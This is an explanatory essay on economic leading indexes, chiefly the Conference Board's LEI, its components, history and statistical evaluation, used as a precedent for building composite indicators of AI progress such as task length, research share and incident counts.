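# Economic leading indexes as a precedent for combining AI indicators

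## What a leading index is

A leading economic index is a single number that tends to fall before a recession begins and rise before it ends. Statisticians calculate it each month from several data series, such as factory orders, stock prices and building permits. An index that combines different series in this way is called a composite index, and each series is a component. The Conference Board, a non-profit research organization in New York, publishes the best-known leading index, the Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the United States, which has ten components. People who track AI also have a mixed collection of measurements, and some have begun to combine them. The economic indexes are the natural precedent, with more than fifty years of published results.

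### The business cycle and who dates it

Market economies grow unevenly. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, the economists who did most to establish the study of business cycles, described these cycles in 1946 as "expansions occurring at about the same time in many economic activities", followed by equally widespread recessions and revivals. A slump in one industry is therefore not a recession. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) explains that expansions and contractions are neither periodic nor symmetric, and that recessions start for a variety of reasons.

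In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body, decides when each recession began and ended. It picks the months of the cycle's turning points, which are the peak, when an expansion ends, and the trough, when a recession ends. The committee has refused to adopt the popular definition of a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. Robert Hall, as its chair, argued that any single measure runs into special problems just when it matters most, and that the committee would keep examining all the data it could and making a judgment.

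The figures for autumn 2026 illustrate his point. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), a blog post, charts the main series that the committee follows, including employment, industrial production, personal income excluding government transfers, and manufacturing and trade sales. The Federal Reserve's annual revision had just lowered industrial production, relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points. Over the same weeks, a new estimate raised third-quarter growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.9 points, to an annual rate of 4.2%. A gap between output and the labor market remained. Anyone judging the economy from one of these series would have reached a different conclusion from someone using another, and would have had to change it a month later.

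Economists often cannot recognize a peak in economic activity until months after it has passed. A company or finance ministry that waits for the official date will learn of a recession when it is well under way. Economists use leading series to try to detect recessions earlier.

### Leading, coincident and lagging series

When a factory's orders begin to shrink, the manager does not know whether the dip will last. Laying off trained workers is expensive, and they may not be available to rehire if business recovers. The manager therefore cancels overtime and shortens shifts first, and lays workers off only if orders stay weak. Later still, many of those workers have not found new jobs, and the average spell of unemployment grows longer.

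The factory example includes all three kinds of cyclical series. Average weekly hours are a leading series, because they turn before the economy as a whole. Employment is a coincident series, which turns at about the same time as the economy. The average duration of unemployment is a lagging series, which turns later. The lead time is the time between a signal, here the cut in hours, and the event it signals.

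Coincident series define the cycle. The Conference Board combines four of them into its Coincident Economic Index (CEI): payroll employment, personal income less transfer payments, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. The Conference Board found that, for the 13 turning points up to 2001, the CEI matched the NBER's dates to the month for eight and was within three months for the rest.

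Lagging series are useful partly because many of them measure business costs, such as interest rates, unit labor costs and stocks of unsold goods relative to sales. When these rise quickly late in an expansion, costs are growing faster than activity. The ratio of the coincident index to the lagging index turned down 8 to 11 months before the business cycle peaks between 1970 and 1990. Lagging series also help confirm that an earlier turn in the other indexes was real.

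The leading index leads the official dates much less regularly than the CEI matches them. From 1959 to 2000, it turned down eight to 20 months before recessions and turned up one to ten months before recoveries. The Conference Board (2026), in its July release, puts the usual lead at around seven months. These leads are calculated in hindsight. At the time, it usually takes more than six months, and sometimes years, to establish that the index has passed a cyclical peak, so a recession may already have begun by then.

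### The ten components

The table lists the present components of the LEI with the usual economic reasons for expecting each to move early.

| Component | What it measures | Why it might move early |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | How long factory employees work | Employers trim hours before they cut jobs |
| Initial claims for unemployment insurance | New applications for unemployment benefits each week | Claims can climb while total employment is still growing; a rise is bad news, so it pulls the index down |
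| Manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials | Goods that customers have ordered from factories | Production follows orders |
| ISM Index of New Orders | A survey by the Institute for Supply Management that asks purchasing managers whether orders are rising or falling | Managers see a change in demand before it reaches output |
| Manufacturers' new orders for nondefense capital goods, excluding aircraft | Orders for machinery and equipment | Firms can easily postpone new equipment when they doubt future demand |
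| Building permits for new private housing | Permission to start building homes | The permit comes before the construction work, the wages and the new furniture |
| S&P 500 stock prices | Share prices of large US companies | Investors pay for the profits they expect |
| Leading Credit Index | The Conference Board's own summary of conditions in credit markets | Credit tightens before borrowers cut their spending |
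| Interest rate spread | The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds minus the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight | Long-term yields sink relative to short-term rates when investors expect a downturn and rate cuts |
| Average consumer expectations for business conditions | Households' answers to surveys about the months ahead | Worried households put off large purchases |

The last column gives two kinds of reasons. Hours, claims, permits and the three measures of orders record early steps in changes to production and employment that have already begun. Stock prices, the credit index, the interest rate spread and consumer expectations depend heavily on what people believe will happen. The first group can give a false signal if customers cancel their orders, and the second can do so if investors and households are all wrong at the same time.

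The components often move in different directions. In June 2026 the interest rate spread raised the LEI the most and the other financial components raised it a little, but consumer expectations were weak and building permits dropped. Overall, the index fell by 0.2%.

### Why combine them

The Conference Board screens each candidate series with a set of tests, including smoothness and prompt publication, and concedes that no series fully passes all of them. The case for a composite is largely that an average of flawed series may still be useful if their flaws differ.

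Suppose each component's monthly change is the sum of a movement that all the components share and an error of its own, which might come from a strike, a storm or a poor survey sample. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of σ, the average of n components contains the full shared movement, but its error has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. With ten components that is 0.32σ, about two-thirds less than the error in a single component.

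Independence is a strong assumption. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error in the average becomes σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ is 0.3, for example, averaging ten components leaves an error of 0.61σ, and averaging a hundred still leaves 0.55σ. Adding more series of the same kind therefore reduces the error very little after the first few. The LEI is somewhat vulnerable to this problem because three of its components measure orders and three come from financial markets. The calculation also assumes that the components are on comparable scales, which is true only after the Conference Board adjusts for their different volatility.

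October 2026 shows both the benefit of averaging and its limits. *Residential Investment Nowcasted Down* (Chinn, 2026) reports that building permits fell by 7.4% that month, when forecasters had expected a fall of 1.4%. The LEI fell by 0.3%, largely because of permits. Averaging reduced the effect of the drop in permits, but this one erratic component still determined the direction of the index that month.

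A composite also helps when forecasters don't know what will cause the next recession. Victor Zarnowitz and Charlotte Boschan, who worked on the indicators at the NBER, wrote in 1975 that no single proven cause explains cyclical fluctuations and that no fixed chain of symptoms accompanies them. Different leading series will do best in different conditions. Unless a forecaster knows that the next recession will start with, say, a credit squeeze, watching the whole group works better than watching credit alone.

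A composite index like the LEI doesn't show how many of its components moved, so the Conference Board also publishes a diffusion index, the percentage of components that are rising over a given span. If seven of the LEI's ten components are rising, the diffusion index is 70; if all ten fall, it is zero. The two indexes can point in different directions because the composite measures the size of movements, while the diffusion index measures how widespread they are. The same fall in the LEI may mean little when one component has plunged and a good deal when seven or eight have declined. The diffusion index is erratic over a single month, but the Conference Board considers it much more reliable over six months.

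### From a list to a monthly release

The method dates from the mid-1930s, when Mitchell and Burns began to compile indicators at the NBER. They published their list in May 1938 as *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, and Geoffrey Moore led much of the later work there. In 1961 the US Bureau of the Census started a monthly report with 80 American series. The report was renamed *Business Conditions Digest* in 1968, and from about that time the Department of Commerce published composite indexes alongside the individual series. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, another Commerce agency, took charge in 1972. By 1995 it wanted to concentrate on the national accounts, and at the end of that year it handed the program to the Conference Board, a private organization. The Conference Board issued its first independent release on January 17, 1996, and still revises the method from time to time.

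### The latest reading

The LEI is scaled so that its 2016 level equals 100. In July 2026, The Conference Board reported a reading of 99.1 for June. In September, The Conference Board (2026) reported 99.5 for August, after a rise of 0.2% in July and a fall of 0.1% in August. Those changes imply a June reading of about 99.4, so the June figure was revised up by about 0.3 points within two months of its first publication.

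The index was unchanged in September, which dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026) described as a surprise. Mark (2026) reports in *The economic data is improving, even with investors still bracing for trouble* that the Conference Board's November 19 release showed the 0.3% decline for October. If the Conference Board did not revise the earlier months, these changes from the August level put the index at roughly 99.2 in October. It rose 0.1% over the six months to October, after falling 0.6% over the previous six. This is stagnation, far from the steep and widespread decline that the Conference Board treats as a recession signal.

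The leading index's level is odder than its monthly changes. The CEI stood at 114.6 in June, also with 2016 as 100. Economic activity had grown by nearly 15%, but the index that should anticipate it was about where it had been in 2016, partly because of a long decline from 2022 that was not followed by a recession. In July The Conference Board itself forecast growth of 1.9% for 2026, and expected strong AI-related business investment to support the economy as consumer spending weakened.

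### The same problem with AI indicators

Measurements of AI differ from one another at least as much as building permits and stock prices do. Test scores are percentages that cost little to collect and are updated frequently, but they saturate once the best models score near the maximum, and the test then no longer measures progress. The length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has no ceiling, but long tasks are expensive to build and grade. Computing power is measured in chips, operations or megawatts and tends to grow by multiples. Revenue is measured in dollars, often with a delay of a quarter. Incident reports are counts that depend on who chooses to report. Expert forecasts are dates or probabilities, and they can change because opinion has shifted, even when nothing new has happened.

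The AI indicators may move in a certain order, much like the events in the factory. Companies buy chips before they train models on them. A new model has test scores before it has many paying customers, and it usually needs users before it can cause many incidents. Computing power would therefore lead, revenue would follow and incident counts would lag. This is a conjecture, and the history of modern AI is too short to test it over many cycles, as Mitchell and Burns could test theirs.

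People want a single number for practical reasons. A legislator or a company board cannot follow dozens of charts, and when the charts conflict, people on each side of an argument can pick the one that suits them. Combining the charts with a formula fixed in advance makes this harder. A government that wants to commit to acting at a certain level of capability or risk also needs a number to compare with that level. And a single test can mislead, for example when a developer has tuned a model to do well on it. Averaging many tests would dilute that error, unless developers have tuned their models to all the popular tests at once, because the errors would then be correlated and remain in the average.

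A few groups already publish AI composites, which are indexes that combine measurements of AI systems or of the AI industry. The makers of the LEI have always been able to rely on the NBER's committee to eventually declare whether a recession began and in which month, and anyone can then check the index against that decision. No comparable body dates turning points in AI, and it is not obvious what event it would date.

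## Deciding what the index should predict

The target of a leading index is the event or quantity it is meant to predict. The LEI's target is a US recession, and the NBER's committee decides whether one has occurred. Barry Beckman, who headed the branch of the Bureau of Economic Analysis that produced the indexes until 1995, wrote in The Conference Board's handbook that a private organization could take over the indexes partly because the committee existed. Its dates provide "an objective standard" for judging the indexes. The Conference Board has no part in choosing the dates, so it cannot redefine a recession to suit its index.

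The official dates also influence which series enter the index. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, explains that researchers scored each candidate partly by how consistently it led the NBER's peaks and troughs. A series lost points for movements that matched no official expansion or contraction. A different list of recessions would have changed the scores and probably the LEI's components.

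Official dates are scarce, however, and they arrive late. The CEI follows the same cycle every month. To test whether a faster way of calculating the LEI was better, researchers at The Conference Board compared how well the old and new versions predicted changes in the CEI from 1970 to 2000. That gave them roughly 370 months of data, compared with nine official turning points. But the CEI cannot replace the committee, because its falls vary in size and someone has to decide which ones count as recessions.

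### Recessions and slowdowns

The composite leading indicators published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are instead meant to anticipate turning points in the gap between a country's output and its long-term trend. The European Union and United Nations' *Handbook on Cyclical Composite Indicators* (2017) calls fluctuations in this gap the growth cycle, and distinguishes it from the classical cycle of expansions and recessions that the NBER dates.

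Suppose an economy's trend growth is 2.5% a year and growth slows to 1% for one year. Output has still risen, so there is no classical recession, but output has dropped about 1.5% relative to trend. If a leading index fell sharply beforehand, that same fall was a false signal of a recession and a correct signal of a downturn in the growth cycle.

Geoffrey Moore of the NBER used the broader target to defend the American index. In *Why the Leading Indicators Really Do Lead* (Moore 1983, first published in 1978), he acknowledged that some sustained declines in the index had come before slowdowns rather than recessions. He found that the index matched every peak and trough since 1948 one to one if slowdowns counted too. Philip Klein, who also worked on the indicators, made a similar argument about two periods of slow growth in the 1960s. The Conference Board lists 1966, 1984 and 1995 as years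 when the index turned down significantly and growth weakened slightly, but no recession followed.

This defense would be much stronger if the index's makers had named slowdowns as a target in advance. Widening the target after a signal has failed can turn most failures into successes, because growth is always speeding up or slowing down a little. The wider target also makes the signal less useful. A company that would close a factory before a recession might do nothing before a slowdown, and it can no longer tell from the signal which to expect.

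Predicting deviations from trend is also difficult in practice because it requires an estimate of the trend, which is least reliable for the latest months, when users need it most. Statisticians call this the end-point problem. New figures shift the estimated trend, so an apparent slowdown can disappear even when the original output data haven't changed. A committee looking for an absolute decline in activity does not need to estimate a trend.

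A target also needs a time limit. Users of the American index commonly treated three monthly falls in a row as the sign of a turning point, but the economist Alan Auerbach complained that they did not say when it was supposed to occur. Without a time limit, no warning can be proved wrong, because another recession will come eventually.

### The dispute over measurement without theory

Tjalling Koopmans was an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago that favored mathematical models of the economy. In *Measurement Without Theory* (Koopmans 1947), he reviewed the 1946 book in which Burns and Mitchell set out the NBER's methods. They had measured the timing and size of cycles in many series without first adopting a theory of what causes cycles. Koopmans compared this to the work of Kepler, who found regularities in the planets' orbits that Newton later explained. Koopmans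 meant the comparison partly as praise, but doubted that economists could leave the theory until later.

Koopmans first argued that nobody can decide what to measure without some idea of how fluctuations arise and why they matter. Burns and Mitchell had looked for long-run changes in the business cycle using seven series, including pig iron production, orders for railroad freight cars and the interest rate on call loans. They justified the choice in a few lines. Koopmans pointed out that wide swings in the call loan rate might not matter if total employment was fairly stable.

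He also thought the method gave policymakers very little to go on. A pattern such as "orders fall before employment does" depends on how consumers, companies and banks all behave. New technology or a new law can change that behavior and break the pattern, and someone who knows only the pattern cannot tell when this will happen. Koopmans called such a regularity "an instrument of unknown reliability". In his view, Burns and Mitchell studied the economy as if nobody could ever learn its inner workings.

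The remaining argument was statistical. Burns and Mitchell lost much of the information in decades of monthly figures by reducing them to the lengths and heights of a few cycles. To test a hypothesis on the original figures, a researcher must specify how chance affects them, which requires some theory of what produced them.

Koopmans noticed that the target, one "reference cycle" dated for the whole economy, depends on Burns and Mitchell's assumption that the economy's many series share a single basic movement. He likened this to the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that one mental factor is common to all abilities. He wrote that the assumption might be a good first approximation, as circular orbits had been for the planets.

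Mitchell died in 1948, and Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the NBER's staff, published the reply in 1949. Fucidji and Neris summarize his case in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*. Vining argued that Burns and Mitchell were searching for hypotheses, and that it was too early to insist on methods designed for testing them. He objected that Koopmans wanted theories to have a certain mathematical form but had not shown that his preferred kind of model, which starts from individuals with fixed motives, could explain business cycles. Vining also thought that an economy might behave in ways that nobody could deduce from the motives of the people in it, and he doubted that research should be judged only by its usefulness to policymakers.

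Fucidji and Neris consider Koopmans's first argument unjust, since Mitchell had surveyed nine theories of the business cycle and the NBER chose its variables with those theories in mind. Their correction is fair, but it is only a partial answer, because a list of everything theorists have mentioned does not establish which of those things matter most.

Moore's essay gives a fuller answer from the NBER school. He explained why many of the components lead, and why a downturn might begin while business is still good. Late in an expansion, wages, interest and other costs tend to rise faster than companies can raise their prices. Profits shrink while output is still growing, so companies cancel plans to expand, and production and jobs then decline. Like Zarnowitz and Boschan, he wanted the index to cover all the likely causes of a recession. Beyond that, he thought everyday reasoning was good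 enough. City managers who know that heavy snow leads to traffic jams can send out the plows without a complex theory of traffic engineering.

Moore's explanations are small theories, so he had partly accepted Koopmans's demand for reasons. But he had not supplied the complete system of equations that Koopmans wanted. Economists could test whether an index could forecast well without such a system.

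### Auerbach's test

Auerbach (1981), in *The Index of Leading Indicators*, tested the government's version of the index, which then had twelve components. Because turning points are so hard to define, he replaced them with two monthly targets, industrial production and the unemployment rate. His equation was, in essence:

yₜ = a + Σ αᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + Σ βᵢ xₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ

Here y is the rate of change of the target, x is the rate of change of the leading index, i counts the months back, and e is the error. The α terms account for how well the target's own past predicts its future. If all the β terms are zero, the index does not improve that prediction. Using data from 1949 to 1977, Auerbach clearly rejected this possibility for both targets.

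He then had a computer find the twelve weights that best fitted each target. The official weights were so nearly equal that replacing them with equal ones made no visible difference. The fitted weights were far from equal and depended heavily on the target. New orders for consumer goods and materials, for example, had a weight of 2.3 for unemployment and −2.6 for industrial production. For unemployment, the fitted index matched the past significantly better than the official one, but for industrial production the improvement was not significant.

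Twelve adjustable weights make it easy to fit past data, so Auerbach also estimated the equations on data up to October 1973 and used them to predict the next four years, which included a severe recession. To allow for publication delays, he used only figures at least three months old. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting each target's monthly percentage change.

| Information used in the forecast | Unemployment rate | Industrial production |
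|---|---|---|
| The target's own past | 3.80 | 1.36 |
| Its past and the official index | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Its past and an index with fitted weights | 3.57 | 1.09 |

The official index reduced the error by about 13% for unemployment and 26% for industrial production. Most of the gain came in the first two years, as the recession unfolded. The fitted index did worse on both targets, and Auerbach found the reason by dividing the full period in two. The best weights had changed between the halves, while the equations with the official weights were stable. The forecasts also got worse when he kept only the six series that earlier research had found useful individually.

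The test has a weakness that favors the official index. Zarnowitz and Boschan had evaluated the series on data that ended in 1970, but they published their list in May 1975, just after the recession that Auerbach used as a test, so that recession may have influenced their choices. Auerbach noted that he had not evaluated the choice of series, the first thing Koopmans had questioned.

Even so, Vining and Moore were right that people could build a useful index before they agreed on a theory of the cycle. Koopmans was also right that observed relationships can shift without notice, as the unstable fitted weights show. His point about policy holds too, because an index can predict unemployment without showing whether a tax cut would reduce it. Someone also had to judge whether unemployment or industrial production mattered more, since the weights that suited one did not suit the other and the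 data could not settle which to predict.

### Present capability and later events

An index of the present capability of AI systems would be a counterpart of the CEI. It might average the best models' scores on tests of programming, mathematics and scientific reasoning. It would predict nothing, so it could not give a false signal, but it could misrepresent what the models can do in practice. It would also depend on the assumption that Koopmans found in the reference cycle, that the things being combined share a single movement. If models improve rapidly at mathematics but hardly at all at managing long projects, that assumption is false and the average will not describe either ability.

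A leading AI index would have to predict a later event or quantity. Test scores would count as a leading indicator only if someone had shown that they rise before that target does, which requires a definition and a separate record of the target. The NBER's researchers had their list of peaks and troughs before they could sort hundreds of series into leading and lagging ones. An AI index has several possible targets, and such a record would be much easier to build for some than for others.

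### AI doing a share of a laboratory's research

One candidate is the month in which AI first does half of the research at a leading AI laboratory. Many people would want advance warning, because AI that speeds up its own development could leave governments little time to respond. But "half of the research" has no obvious meaning. Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to spend 60% of their hours writing code and 40% choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI now does 90% of the coding and 10% of the other work, it does 58% of the old workload, and by that measure the event has already happened. A panel that counted only choosing experiments and interpreting the results would put AI's share at 10%.

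Someone would have to fix the definition of the event in advance and then apply it. The laboratory has the necessary records, but it may want to announce the event early to impress investors, or late to avoid regulation. An outside panel would be more credible if it could see the laboratory's internal data. The NBER's committee has an easier job in this respect because it can work from published statistics.

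A laboratory can also pass 50% for the first time only once, and one event provides almost no evidence about how often an index gives false signals. Counting several laboratories, or adding thresholds of 25% and 75%, would produce more dates. But the laboratories use similar methods and buy similar chips, so they might all pass the thresholds at about the same time, and the extra dates would add little independent evidence. The share will also probably trend upward, as have chip sales, electricity use and the number of AI papers. All of these series will have risen before the event, whether or not they are related to it.

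### The length of tasks completed

With a continuous target, forecasters could check a new result every few months instead of waiting for a single date, and nobody would have to declare that an event had occurred. One example is the length of tasks that the best AI model completes half the time. The organization that runs the tests would still have a good deal of influence, because a different set of tasks would give a different length. Whenever it replaced the tasks, it would need to link the old and new sets carefully.

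Task length does not cycle like the economy. Suppose it has been doubling every six months and now stands at one hour. Extending that trend gives four hours in a year. An index that also predicts four hours adds nothing, even if its correlation with task length is nearly perfect. Auerbach's comparison with the target's own past is therefore essential here.

The makers could target growth relative to its recent average, much as the OECD targets deviations from trend. If H is the task length, the number of doublings over the next twelve months is log₂(Hₜ₊₁₂/Hₜ), and the target would be this number minus its recent average. In the example, the average is two doublings a year. If the length rises from one hour to eight, it has doubled three times, and the index should get credit only if it predicted the extra doubling. If the length reaches only two hours, it has doubled once, which counts as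 a downturn even though the models have improved.

The end-point problem would be worse than it is for the OECD, which can estimate a trend from decades of output data. With only a few years of task lengths, the index's makers could not reliably distinguish a lasting acceleration from one unusually good model. Growth in task length would still be easier to score than the laboratory's research share. Its main drawback is that few people care about task length for its own sake, so the makers would also have to show that it is related to consequences people do care about.

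### A count of serious incidents

Incidents are closer to those consequences. An index might try to predict how many incidents in the next year will cause deaths or financial losses above a stated amount. Incidents can recur, unlike the first passing of a threshold, and a regulator or an independent database could decide which ones qualify. Finding them all is harder. If a new law requires companies to report incidents, the count may jump even though the systems haven't changed. The index's makers could count only disasters that nobody can conceal, but then most years might have none.

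The count is also likely to rise simply because more people use AI. If incidents go from 20 to 40 a year while the number of users triples, incidents per user fall by a third. A hospital administrator deciding whether to buy a system would want the rate, and an emergency service would need the total. The index's makers have to choose between the rate and the total before they look for leading series, because an index that predicts the total well may predict little more than sales.

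Successful warnings would complicate the record further. Moore observed that city managers often prevent a traffic jam by clearing the snow promptly. Similarly, a developer might see the index rise, withdraw a dangerous model and avoid the incidents, and the record would show a false signal. Central banks create this problem for the LEI when they cut interest rates in response to weak data, but a developer can stop its own model far more directly than a central bank can stop a recession. The index's makers would therefore need to record what developers and regulators did after each signal, as well as whether the incidents occurred.

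## Choosing the components

Once the makers of an index have chosen a target, they can look for series that move before it does. They have far more candidates than they will use. As Zarnowitz recounts, Mitchell and Burns examined nearly 500 series for their 1938 list and chose 21 as the most trustworthy. Moore examined about 800 for the next list, in 1950.

Mitchell and Burns also described an ideal indicator. It would cover at least half a century, lead every recovery by the same interval, and move so smoothly that each change of direction signaled a turn in business activity. No such series existed, so later researchers had to judge how far each candidate fell short of the ideal.

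### The six tests

In the 1960s Moore and Julius Shiskin, the chief economic statistician at the Census Bureau, sorted the requirements into six tests, which The Conference Board later adopted. Conformity means that a series rises in expansions and falls in recessions, with few extra swings. Consistent timing means that it turns a similar number of months before the economy each time. A series that falls anywhere from two to 30 months before each recession conforms well but is little help in predicting when one will start.

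Economic significance means there is a good reason for the series to lead. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, considered this essential, because a relationship that economists understand is more likely to last. They also preferred broad series. For example, department store sales may stop being informative if shoppers switch to other stores, but total retail sales should remain so.

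Statistical adequacy depends on how the figures are produced. Moore and Shiskin asked whether companies reported them directly, whether the sample was properly random, whether the figures covered the whole month, and whether the method had stayed the same long enough to compare one decade with another.

Smoothness and prompt publication both affect how soon users can recognize a turn. With an erratic series, they must wait several months to be sure that a fall is more than noise. Zarnowitz added this wait to the publication delay for 110 indicators and found an average lag of 4.1 months, with 3.6 months for weekly and monthly series and 5.3 for quarterly ones. A series that leads by six months and has the average lag therefore gives users about two months' warning.

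Since 1975 the index has contained only series that are at least monthly. Corporate profits, which were central to Moore's explanation of downturns, left the index that year because the figures were quarterly and late.

### One series scored

Moore and Shiskin scored each series out of 100 on every test and took a weighted average. The table shows their scores for new orders received by manufacturers of durable goods, such as machinery and cars, from 1920 to 1965.

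| Test | Weight | Mark | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | 75 | Orders come early in the investment process and cover much of the economy |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | 72 | Good reporting and sampling, but breaks in the series in 1928 and 1938 and no published estimate of error |
| Conformity | 20% | 88 | Matched every expansion and contraction, with one extra cycle |
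| Consistent timing | 20% | 84 | Led at nearly every turn, but by very different intervals at peaks |
| Smoothness | 10% | 60 | Users need about three months to distinguish a cyclical movement from noise |
| Prompt publication | 10% | 80 | Out by the 20th of the next month, but no weekly figures |

The total is 0.2 × (75 + 72 + 88 + 84) + 0.1 × (60 + 80) = 77.8, which they rounded to 78. This was a high score. The average series got 62, and none reached 90.

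Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *Instructions for Assigning Scores to Indicators*, give the formulas behind the marks. Most of the conformity mark came from 300 × (0.200 − P), where P is the probability that a series unrelated to the business cycle would, by chance, match it as well as the series being scored. Once their usual lead is allowed for, orders rose in all nine expansions and fell in all nine contractions, so P was almost zero and orders got the maximum of 60 points.

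Another 20 points depended on false turns. The formula was 80 × (0.25 − E/T), where E is the number of extra turns in the series and T is the number of turns in the business cycle. Orders had two extra turns, a peak in January 1951 and a trough a year later, and the cycle had 20 turns, so they got 80 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 12. They also got 10 points for having no recent lapses and 6 out of 10 for the size of their swings, which brought the conformity mark to 88.

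The total hides a serious weakness in the timing. Orders led by a median of eight months at peaks, but the standard deviation of these leads was 10.1 months, so someone watching orders alone would have had little idea when the next recession would start. Moore and Shiskin calculated the points for regularity as 2 × (10 − the standard deviation), with a minimum of zero, so orders got none at peaks. Orders still scored 75 for timing at peaks because they had led at all but one.

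As a check, Moore and Shiskin generated a series from random numbers and scored it against the real business cycle from four starting dates. It scored zero for conformity every time, and for timing it scored zero three times and 26 once. It scored 60 for smoothness, the same as durable goods orders, so a high smoothness score is not evidence of a link with the economy.

The marks for economic significance are the crudest part of the system. Moore and Shiskin tried to rate each series by its role in theories of the business cycle, but gave up and assigned 75 to broad series and 50 to narrow ones. Koopmans had wanted a reason for measuring one thing rather than another, but these marks reflect only how much of the economy a series covers.

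An index needs series from different parts of the economy, and Zarnowitz explains that the makers of the leading index accepted some with lower scores to get that range. On data from 1947 to 1980, its components had an average score of 74, compared with 71 for all 47 leading series. Combining the components made much more difference than selecting them. They averaged 68 for smoothness, while the index itself scored 100.

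### Eight lists

The table follows the leading series from 1938 to 2012. It leaves out some smaller changes, including many cases in which one measure of an activity replaced another.

| List | What entered | What left | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Working hours, building contracts, stock prices, wholesale prices, business failures and several single industries | – | Few series covered the whole economy; the list was for recoveries only |
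| 1950 (8 series) | Durable goods orders, new incorporations | Single industries, such as truck and inner tube production | Broader data; the list now covered recessions too |
| 1960 (12) | Hiring and layoff rates, change in inventories, corporate profits | No activity dropped outright | Wider coverage |
| 1966 (12) | Consumer credit, ratio of prices to labor costs, orders for plant and equipment | Layoff rate, business failures, commercial building contracts | Poor recent timing of failures and building contracts; enough other labor series |
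| 1975 (12) | Speed of suppliers' deliveries, real money supply, liquid assets; layoff rate restored | Profits, ratio of prices to labor costs, consumer credit | Late data, poor recent timing, high inflation |
| 1989 (11) | Consumer expectations, change in unfilled orders | Inventories, credit; business formation had left in 1987 | Late or deteriorating data |
| 1996 (10) | Interest rate spread | Sensitive materials prices, change in unfilled orders | Erratic prices; forecasters already used the spread widely |
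| 2012 (10) | Leading Credit Index, ISM new orders, a new measure of consumer expectations, capital goods orders without aircraft | Real money supply from 1990 onward, suppliers' deliveries, the old versions of the other two | Poor results in tests of recession prediction; changes in the economy |

Events unrelated to the business cycle forced some of the changes. The 1966 list included the number of people whom public employment offices placed in jobs. The Department of Labor then told the offices to concentrate on disadvantaged workers, who took more staff time to place, and placements slowed. In 1969 the index's makers replaced the series with new claims for unemployment insurance. The measure of business formation deteriorated partly because good current data on new business telephones disappeared after the breakup of AT&T.

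### Materials prices, consumer credit and money

Every list until 1996 included some measure of the prices of basic materials. These prices react quickly when manufacturers need more or less copper, rubber or scrap steel. Moore narrowed the measure to industrial materials in 1960 because weather and farm policy disturbed food prices. In *The 1966 List of Indicators*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) gave industrial materials prices a score of 67 overall but only 44 for timing, because they had led at 13 of 21 turning points.

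In 1975 Zarnowitz and Boschan replaced the level of prices with its percentage change, which had led more consistently since the late 1960s. But The Conference Board later found that the series had gone up and down many times since the early 1980s and that it scored low for its performance from 1987 to 1995. In a history of the lists for The Conference Board's handbook, Philip Klein suggested that the prices might have been following slowdowns that never became recessions, that the data might have become worse, or that a fairly reliable indicator might have stopped working.

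Consumer credit entered the leading index in 1966 as the monthly change in instalment debt, which is what households owe on cars and other goods bought in instalments. It had led the economy at 11 of 14 turning points, by a median of ten months. Zarnowitz and Boschan removed it in 1975 because the figures were late, had recently been very erratic, and were turning at about the same time as the economy at troughs. Credit returned in February 1983 as a broader measure that included business borrowing. This measure replaced one of liquid assets and had a better recent record.

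Accounts differ on when credit was removed for the second time. Klein's table includes it in the 1989 list but not in the 1996 list. Zarnowitz dates the removal to January 1989, and his date is more likely to be right because the 11 components he lists for that year do not include credit. He regretted the removal and presumed that poor data were the reason. Nobody had decided that credit no longer mattered, and the index gained a different measure of credit conditions in 2012.

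The money supply is the most awkward of the three cases. Zarnowitz and Boschan added it, adjusted for inflation, in 1975, first using M1, which is mainly cash and checking accounts. Banking deregulation and new interest-bearing accounts then changed where people kept their money, and in 1979 the index's makers switched to M2, which also includes savings deposits. Real M2 missed six of the 14 turning points from 1953 to 1982, more than any other component, but it stayed in the index for decades. Klein observed that it was the only leading indicator controlled by an outside agency, the Federal Reserve. He did not think this disqualified it, but a change of policy could alter how the series behaved.

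The Conference Board (2012) announced that the Leading Credit Index would replace real M2 as part of the first major overhaul of the components since 1996. According to The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes*, the index still uses real M2 for the years before 1990 and the Leading Credit Index from then on. The index's long history therefore combines two different sets of components.

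The Leading Credit Index is itself a composite, with six measures when it was introduced. Two were interest rate spreads: one from the market for interest rate swaps, and the other between LIBOR, a rate for lending between banks, and Treasury bills. The others were investors' borrowing from their brokers, a survey of investors' optimism, the Federal Reserve's survey of bank loan officers, and borrowing against securities. The index has also needed updating, and the *Conference Board Leading Economic Index January 2022 Technical Notes* (2022) describe a change that left LIBOR in the calculation only for 1990 to 1998.

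### The tests behind the 2012 revision

By 2011 researchers had better statistical tools than Moore and Shiskin's scorecard. Levanon, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Revisions for The Conference Board Leading Economic Index®*, first used a probit model, which converts an indicator's recent movements into a probability of recession. They compared these probabilities with what happened, counting a recession as 1 and an expansion as 0, and calculated a score from the errors, with lower scores being better.

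On data from 1959 to 2011, the three worst components for forecasting one to two quarters ahead were suppliers' deliveries (0.277), real M2 (0.272) and consumer expectations (0.256), where lower scores are better. New claims for unemployment insurance were the best, at 0.173. The old index scored 0.140 with M2 and 0.135 without it, so including M2 made it slightly worse.

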